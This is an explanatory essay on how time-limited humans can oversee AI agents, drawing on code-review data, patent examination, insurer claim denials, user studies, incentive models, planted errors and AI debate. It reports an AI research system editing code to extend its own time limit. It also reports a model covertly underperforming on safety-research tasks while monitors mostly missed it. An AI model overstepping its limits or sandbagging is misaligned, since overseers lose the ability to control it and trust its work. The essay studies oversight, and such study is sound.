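# Overseeing agents with far less time than they have

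## The gap between the reviewer's time and the agent's work

An overseer is the person or body responsible for judging an agent's work and deciding whether to accept it, correct it or stop it. The agent is whoever does the work, such as an AI system writing software, a manager running a company, or a firm operating under a regulator's licence. The agent usually knows more about the work than the overseer does, having done it. An overseer can narrow that difference by spending time on the work, but most overseers have too little time. A person supervising AI systems may have a few minutes to review something that took hours of computation, and the gap widens as the systems run longer, faster and in greater numbers.

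The problem is much older than computers. The German sociologist Max Weber described it in *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920. He wrote that a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing experts, and that it makes little difference whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or an electorate. Company directors who meet a few times a year are in much the same position with their managers.

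Economists call the study of such relationships principal-agent theory, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies it to AI. The theory starts from information asymmetry, meaning that the agent knows things about its work or situation that the overseer does not. This asymmetry takes two forms.

Hidden action is effort or conduct that the overseer cannot observe. A tiler who skips the waterproof layer behind a shower wall leaves a bathroom that looks sound at inspection. An AI example is the AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built to carry out research from first idea to written paper. When experiments ran past their time limit in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, recounts the episode and points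 out that an agent's shortcuts can be invisible in the final result.

Hidden information is something the agent knows and the overseer doesn't. For example, a division manager who asks the board for money to expand a factory may already have heard that the factory's largest customer is leaving. Or suppose a coding agent reads four hundred files before changing one of them. Two of the files contain conflicting rules for rounding invoices, and the agent follows one. The reviewer sees a ten-line change and has no reason to suspect that the agent had a choice.

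Software can record every command an AI agent runs, so the agent's conduct often stays hidden only because no one has time to read the record. Passi and Singh point out that an agent loses much of its practical value if users must review every action, but that approval prompts and progress reports only look like supervision if users see too little. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for agency problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on agents that act at such speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

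### How much one person can read

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day, or 90,000 words. Twenty AI agents each produce 50,000 words of code, reports and logs a day, or one million words together. The reviewer can therefore read at most 9% of the output once. If the reviewer divides the six hours evenly, each agent gets 18 minutes, enough time to read 4,500 of its 50,000 words.

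The share a reviewer can read is their reading capacity divided by the agents' total output, which is the number of agents times the output of each. Reading capacity can hardly grow, because people cannot read much faster or for many more hours. Doubling either the number of agents or the output of each cuts the share to 4.5%. Reading everything twice has the same effect, and careful checking usually takes more than one reading. Reading the whole million words even once would take twelve such reviewers.

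That leaves 91% of the work unread. If the overseer holds it back until someone has read it, a queue builds up. Letting it through unread, or skimming to cover more of it, avoids the queue but makes the review less thorough.

### What software companies have measured

Software offers some of the best evidence on which of these happens, because code review records timestamps. A programmer submits a set of changes, which most companies call a pull request and Meta calls a diff, and a colleague reads it before it is added to the shared code.

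*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of significant lines in each human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If both rates apply to the same body of changes, each developer was sending about three times as many lines to review as a year before (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Outside Meta, *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter from the developer-analytics vendor DX, reports that median pull request size grew by 64% in DX's own data.

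Spending is a rougher measure of volume. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That sum covers what the models read as well as what they write, so it can't be converted into pages to review, but it is a lot of machine work for one person to be responsible for.

The broadest study of what happens next is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells engineering analytics, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. In the August version, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but finished software did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to code review. Their November revision covers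 655 firms, and Woodruff (2026) reports its figures in a newsletter article, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, the active review took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Resolved tasks rose by only 13.7%, an estimate Chen and Stratton call borderline.

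These firms mostly let the queue grow, and they also moved people from coding to review. Labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7%, and labour spent on review rose by an estimated 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams under such pressure start approving work without properly checking it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper, with two reservations: firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports is a poor guide to serious outages.

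A related study puts a number on how tightly human effort limits the whole process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for the other, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A textbook production formula shows what 0.25 implies. Let output be

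Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity; the equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration. Starting from A = H = 1, doubling the AI effort raises output by 21%. Unlimited AI effort raises it by 26% and no further, so long as human effort stays where it was.

Reviewers' own accounts are less reassuring than the Jellyfish records. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, followed by a survey of 2,590. Of the respondents who were already working before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Thirty-five percent said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time, and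 41% felt pressure to go faster that often. Authors who could not explain or justify their own changes had become more common according to 49%, and less common according to 26%. One interviewee used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly but now checks every change as closely as an intern's, because there is no way to tell how closely the colleague looked at it.

These are self-reports from one company, with a response rate of about 9%, but they are compatible with the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton measured. Reviewers can spend more time on each change and still not check it properly, because the changes are larger and come with less explanation. The median respondent already spent six to ten hours a week on review. Earlier research cited by Houck found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on it, which is under three hours of a forty-hour week.

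AI review had not solved the problem either. In the same survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster. But Newman and colleagues found that no measure of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

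Coding agents do not seem to be the only cause of hurried approvals. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers from repositories without agents as a comparison group. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Developers in the comparison group may well have used other AI tools, so AI could still have contributed to the change there.

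A survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) agrees with the developers' complaints but deserves more caution, because it was paid for by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so gains if human review looks overwhelmed. LeadDev polled 377 engineers and engineering leaders, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. While 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said that they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

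### When checking is cheaper than doing

A reviewer sometimes doesn't need to read what the agent wrote, although the reading example assumed otherwise. For example, a person looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 needs 23 divisions to find the first factor by trying the prime numbers in order. Confirming the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication, regardless of how the factors were found or how many wrong turns came first. Checking is quick here because the question has an exact test and the answer includes everything the test requires.

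Some software work is like this. Some of Meta's code changes come from fixed rewriting rules, such as one that moves every program from an old interface to a new one. According to Adams and colleagues, reviewers can approve such a rule once, and the changes it generates then need no individual AI or human review. The review therefore takes the same effort for ten changes as for ten thousand. When an AI model writes each change separately, the output varies, so Meta's system has to examine every one.

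The saving shrinks when the available test covers only part of what matters. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but created a new fault in how people view their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in. Tests of the original problem could not have revealed the new fault. A single example is enough to show that a change has a fault. But a reviewer who approves a change is more or less asserting that it has none, and showing that may require considering every line and how it interacts with the rest of the program.

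Reviewers also need time to learn the background. According to Woodruff, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the Harvard data, so a firm cannot add much review capacity simply by hiring. In science, there may be no quick way to check a result, because its reliability depends on the method behind it. Passi and Singh saw agents appear to complete laboratory tasks, but closer review revealed a shortcut or misaligned data. A scientist who wants to rule that out has to retrace the analysis, which can take nearly as long as doing the work again.

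Some researchers would take people out of the process. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can now meet every goal of review at lower cost, and that compulsory human inspection of their code only appears to provide assurance and becomes the next bottleneck. The queue figures support the claim about the bottleneck. But an organisation that hands verification to agents still needs a way to tell whether those agents are right, and it has no more human hours for that than before.

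### Measuring a judge

AI safety researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker or busier overseer correctly judge a more capable AI system. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. In experiments on these methods, a person or model called the judge gives the verdict. The experimenters know the correct answer, called the ground truth, and keep it from the judge so that they can score the verdict.

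The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes as correct, matters especially when time is short. If 20 out of 100 outputs are wrong and the judge passes 5 of those 20, the rate is 25%. A judge can have high overall accuracy and still have a high false acceptance rate. For example, a judge who approves all 100 outputs without looking is right 80 times out of 100, but has a false acceptance rate of 100%.

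We can score the reviewer with twenty agents in the same way. Suppose that errors are spread evenly through the million words and that the reviewer accepts all unread work. If s is the share of the work that the reviewer reads and d is the share of errors they catch in what they read, the false acceptance rate is 1 − s × d. A reviewer who reads 9% of the work and catches every error in it has a false acceptance rate of 91%. If they miss half of those errors, the rate rises only to 95.5%. When the reviewer reads 9% of the work, more skill or concentration can therefore lower the rate by at most 9 percentage points. A larger reduction requires a check that covers more than the reviewer can read, or knowledge of where the errors are likely to be.

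## What reviewers catch in the time they have

Reviewers miss some errors, and the share they miss depends partly on how much time they have. This effect is hard to measure in an ordinary workplace, because people who get less time usually also differ in experience or handle different work. The US Patent and Trademark Office offers something close to an experiment, because it gives examiners less time for each application when it promotes them.

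### Patent examiners and drug reviewers

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious. The average examiner spends 19 hours on an application, which includes reading it, searching for earlier patents and publications, writing a decision and answering the applicant's arguments. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts that time by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through their promotions, using records of more than a million applications that the patent office closed between 2002 and 2012.

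An examiner's time per application falls by about half between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points over that range, or 15 to 28%, after allowing for years of experience. These figures imply that an examiner who granted about 67% of applications with the full time would grant between 77% and 86% with half of it. Examiners with less time also searched less for prior art and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

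Most of the errors are patents that should have been refused, because US law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who cannot give reasons for refusing must grant it. A rejection needs an argument, while a notice of allowance needs almost no explanation, so an examiner who runs out of time tends to grant the patent.

Examiners gain experience as they are promoted, and that experience could also change their standards. Written Description (2014), a blog whose author was the paper's discussant at a conference, pointed to earlier work in which Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. Frakes and Wasserman can largely separate the effect of experience from the effect of having fewer hours. Some promotions raise an examiner's pay without reducing the hours, and examiners reach the promotions that do reduce hours after different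 numbers of years. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not simply get the better inventions.

It is harder to show that the additional grants are mistakes, because examiners with plenty of time may refuse patents that they should grant. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average, and support this with evidence from abroad. After promotions that cut examiners' time, inventors who received US patents were less likely to get patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review recent work, later challenges to the patents in the US also suggest that hurried examiners make more mistakes. Jotwell also reports an estimate that more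 thorough examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs.

The evidence on drugs is more disputed. Under the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted deadlines for its decisions in return for fees from manufacturers. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The first estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare.

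The FDA rejected the conclusion and prepared a rebuttal, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time. The finding could also have another explanation, since a drug that raises difficult questions is likely to keep reviewers busy until the deadline and may turn out less safe for the same reason. Drug review has nothing like the random assignment of patent applications, so the patent study is much better evidence that lack of time itself causes errors.

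### Signing off in 1.2 seconds

Hurried reviewers can also err towards rejection. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the US health insurer Cigna used for certain tests and procedures. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with those for which the company considered the test or procedure necessary. Cigna paid the claims that matched and sent the rest to its doctors. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one of them said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

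Internal records from 2022 showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate.

One of the patients was a physician, and Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and overturned the decision. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so it would rarely have found out when a denial was wrong.

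Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a longer statement, it wrote that the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and only matches codes, without any AI. Patients have already had their treatment when the system checks a claim, and their doctors can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna also wrote that its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, but it did not say how long those reviews take.

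Simple code matching may well be right in most cases, but a doctor can't find the exceptions in 1.2 seconds without the file. If the former employees' account is right, the signature met a legal requirement for human review but did almost nothing to make the decisions more accurate.

Cigna's doctors and the patent examiners both tended to choose whatever took the least work, which meant granting the patent for the examiners and accepting the software's decision for the doctors. People who check AI agents are usually closer to the doctors' position, since the agent presents a finished result that they can accept with one click.

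### People checking AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes made by Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent operates a web browser. The system logs the agent's steps, with explanations and screenshots. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

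In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

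The second study compared three ways of summarising the log. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants correctly handled 39% of the trials in which the agent's answer was wrong, compared with 52% for a written summary with links to the evidence and 65% for a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because searching the right site and then comparing prices is a sensible plan even if the agent read the wrong price.

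The researchers then built an interface that showed the list of requirements, with green ticks beside those the agent had met and links to the relevant parts of the log. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary log to 77% with the new interface, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of verdict imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, a false acceptance rate of 46%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers.

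The new interface made people faster. Those who found an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. It also made people more confident when they missed an error, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. They were about as confident when they accepted a right answer (4.7), so a manager could not have used confidence to tell which approvals to double-check. The researchers suspect the green ticks contributed. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. With 12 participants, all these estimates are rough, and the difference in speed is compatible with no effect.

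*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied programmers in more detail. Each of its 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, and in the remaining two it had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

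Participants easily identified the visible failures, and they could not finish a task until its checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the checks. For example, they ran an example or asked the agent to review its own code. But much of this could not have exposed the defect. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 40 cases participants examined risks specific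 to the task, and in 35 they obtained evidence that could have revealed the defect. They misread that evidence in five of the 35.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code after they had found the defect, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the others find it. Participants who recognised the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with stopping to read and think.

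Skill also appears to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The rate also varied widely with the defect, and participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

Experienced professionals take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is a reasonable way to save time when the tests are good, but an agent often writes both the code and the tests, and it may overlook the same requirement in both.

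### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Half of the answers in Microsoft's third study were wrong, and so was two-thirds of the code the agent first produced in *Looks Fine to Me*. A good agent in everyday use makes far fewer mistakes, which makes each remaining mistake harder to catch.

Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review decades of research on this and related problems. When a machine is usually right, the people supervising it check it less. Users who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who hand over most of a task gradually lose the skills they need to check it. *Looks Fine to Me* gives this last claim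 mixed support. More skilled programmers were better at detection, but people who often delegated work to AI did no worse than those who rarely did.

Even when no machine has made a suggestion, people are more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find.

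A short calculation shows why someone might demand stronger evidence. Let p be the share of outputs that are bad. Suppose that something about an output looks suspicious, and that it is r times as likely to appear in a bad output as in a good one. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally costly, flagging the output is worthwhile only when

r > (1 − p)/p.

At p = 50%, the threshold is 1, so any evidence that points towards an error is enough. At p = 1%, it is 99. If a missed error is k times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to (1 − p)/(pk), which is 1 again when p is 1% and k is 99. A reviewer used to good outputs may therefore set a threshold that is sensible for ordinary mistakes but dangerously high for serious ones.

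Even a fairly attentive reviewer gets little reward for the effort. Suppose that an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad. A reviewer catches 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. On average the results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Good outputs | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All outputs | 56.5 | 943.5 | 1,000 |

Three bad outputs pass, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Only 7 of the 56.5 flags, about 12%, point to real errors. If each flag takes 20 minutes to look into, checking them all takes nearly 19 hours, and less than two and a half of those hours go to real errors. The reviewer's verdicts are right about 95% of the time, but approving every output unread would be right 99% of the time.

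If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are bad, and the reviewer stays just as careful, about 1.4% of flags are real, or about 70 false alarms for each error found. Colleagues who have to investigate them are likely to complain, and the reviewer's easiest response is to flag less.

### What it costs to keep a reviewer trying

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the Wharton School, built an economic model of this problem in which a reviewer costs more to motivate as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a more general version, and a simple case of it shows how the paradox arises.

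An AI system gives a wrong answer with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and corrects a wrong answer with probability e. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so this is a case of hidden action. Instead, the employer pays an amount R for every answer that turns out to be right. The reviewer's expected gain from one task is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

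This is largest when e = Rp, so the employer must pay R = 0.7/p to get the reviewer to catch 70% of errors. That is 7 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 70 at 1% and 700 at 0.1%, though the reviewer's effort costs only 0.245 each time. The required payment rises as errors get rarer because the reviewer would collect R for nearly every task even without checking anything, and effort only makes a difference when the AI has made a mistake.

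More elaborate pay schemes do not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether the answers were right, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. The result covers bonuses for reaching a target, random spot checks of ordinary work, and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For other schemes, the lower bound they prove grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

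The result depends heavily on the proof's assumption that pay can't fall below zero. An employer who could fine the reviewer would need far less money. With an error rate of 1%, a fine of 70 for each missed error gives the same incentive as a payment of 70 for each right answer, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would pay only 0.21 in fines per task on average. But each fine would be nearly 300 times the cost of the effort, and few people would take a job on those terms. The model also leaves out professional pride, fear of dismissal and concern for whoever the error would harm. These can keep people working carefully for no extra pay, though probably not through thousands of outputs without errors.

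*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives some experimental support to the idea that incentives matter. It tested bonuses that varied with the situation, designed to reward people for checking the AI when their own judgement was likely to help. The bonuses improved the joint results of people and AI, but more careful review took more mental effort and time, so people completed fewer tasks. Some participants also relied on the AI less even when it was clearly better than they were.

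Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's research, says a company might rationally respond by putting off using the AI, accepting the occasional failure without human review, or even choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI that is weak in predictable places, and the simple model shows how much this can save. If all 10 bad outputs in the earlier example fall within a recognisable group of 50, the error rate in that group is 20%, and a payment of 3.5 per right answer is enough to get a 70% catch rate. The employer needs to offer this on only those 50 outputs, for a total of at most 175. If the same 10 errors could be anywhere, the employer would have to offer 70 per right answer on all 1,000 outputs, for a total of nearly 70,000.

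### Planting known errors

Often no one can tell in advance where the errors will be, but an overseer can still make errors more common by adding some on purpose. Airports have done this for years. Software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener whether they spotted the fake.

Yin and colleagues propose the same thing for people who check AI. The employer takes a small, random share of tasks whose answers it already knows and replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one. The reviewer gets a bonus b for correcting each of these "sentinel tasks". If a share s of all tasks are sentinels, the reviewer in the simple model chooses e = sb. With 5% sentinels, a bonus of 14 produces a 70% catch rate. The employer then pays 0.49 per task on average, compared with almost 70 under the earlier scheme, and this amount stays the same however rarely the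 AI makes mistakes.

Planted errors also let the overseer measure what reviewers miss. Without them, the overseer in the example with 1,000 outputs would see the seven errors the reviewer caught but wouldn't know that three had passed. Suppose the overseer adds 50 outputs with known errors and the reviewer catches 35. That suggests a catch rate of 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. If the reviewer also caught seven real errors, there were probably about ten, and about three got through.

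This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. The defects in *Looks Fine to Me* differed in difficulty by a factor of nine. Suppose an overseer planted errors like the easiest of them, but the real errors were like the hardest. If a reviewer caught seven real errors, the overseer would estimate that the reviewer had missed about two, when the actual number would be about eighty.

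There is some evidence that planting errors also makes people better at finding real ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* describes a field experiment in which people labelled data where positive cases were rare, and received feedback on test items with known answers. They missed fewer positive cases when half of the test items were positive than when a fifth were, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Participants became no less confident when they were wrong.

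The benefit may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the numbers could easily change in a larger study. If the pattern holds, an overseer would need to plant errors quite often to keep reviewers alert, and each planted error takes time reviewers could have spent on real work.

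Reviewers must also be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, since otherwise they could collect every bonus and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected, since these look natural, but a company may not have many. The alternative is to alter good answers slightly. This makes it easy to produce many errors, though it is harder to make them convincing. Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong to earn the bonus, or they could earn it by flagging every output. In software, someone also has to make sure that a planted bug never reaches customers if the reviewer misses it.

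An overseer can only plant kinds of failure they already know about, and some failures leave no particular error to find. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that, on matched coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

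## How a short check can settle a long debate

The reviewer with twenty agents had time to read only 9% of their output, so they could catch at most 9% of evenly spread errors. An assistant who had already found an error and could point to it would help far more than faster reading. Debate tries to provide such an assistant by rewarding a second AI system for exposing mistakes in the first system's work.

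### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one. The verdicts are used to train the systems, so they can later answer questions without debating.

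Suppose someone asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have favoured Bali at first, then Alaska, then Bali again, so the debate has to continue until neither system can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The two systems have narrowed their disagreement to one fact about passports, so the judge doesn't have to compare the beaches or the weather.

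Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A full explanation of why a move is best would have to cover a huge number of possible continuations. But a beginner can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score, and the result is good evidence about the move.

The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to make the lie fit all the surrounding facts, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to rule against a debater for a single exposed flaw, even if the debater's other points were convincing. If the assumption holds, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as persuasively as they can. It may hold in some settings but not in others, and only experiments can settle where it does.

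The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used programs instead of people. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, which had to identify the digit from six pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. When the six pixels were picked at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters picked them, the correct digit won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, so early commitment matters. The experiment also made lying unusually hard, since neither debater could fake a pixel.

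Debate can help even when the judge has no quick way to check an answer directly. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but no one knows an equally quick way to confirm how many primes there are below some very large number. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers 11 below 32 and 8 from 32 to 63. The 11 is right, so her opponent, Bob, challenges the 8. Alice then has to split that range in two, and Bob again picks a half with a wrong count. At each split, the judge only checks that the counts for the two halves add up to Alice's count for the whole range. After six splits, Alice is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that 63 is 7 × 9. A debate over the number of primes below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion,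 takes 40 splits.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who does only a polynomial amount of work can decide every problem in a class called PSPACE by judging a debate with perfect play. An amount is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding who wins from a given position in Go, if the game has a limit on its length. The proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm, so Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and make no promise about real debates.

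### Checking one line of a sum

The prime-counting debate needs a new round for every split. In cross-examination, one debater writes out every intermediate step and the other points to a single wrong one, so the debate reaches the disputed step at once. The technique goes back to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 *Writeup* of their work on debate.

For example, Alice has to add eight amounts. The correct total is 166, but she claims that it is 176 and writes out these running totals:

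| Line | Amount | Alice's running total | Correct running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 27 | 41 | 41 |
| 3 | 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 31 | 81 | 81 |
| 5 | 18 | 109 | 99 |
| 6 | 22 | 131 | 121 |
| 7 | 5 | 136 | 126 |
| 8 | 40 | 176 | 166 |

Bob points to line 5. The judge reads the previous total, 81, the amount, 18, and Alice's new total, 109, and rules against her without knowing the correct total or looking at any other line. Bob would lose if he pointed to line 6, 7 or 8, because although Alice's totals there are also wrong, each follows correctly from the line before.

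Alice can put the mistake in a different line or spread it over several, but if she starts from the right amounts and ends with the wrong total, at least one addition must be wrong. If all her additions are right, the judge will reject any objection Bob makes. Even with a million amounts, the judge would check only one addition.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a measure of the judge's effort. The measure applies to a function f that gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict, as long as the debater on the correct side plays well. It counts the bits that the judge reads from the debate and from the input, but not the length of the debate.

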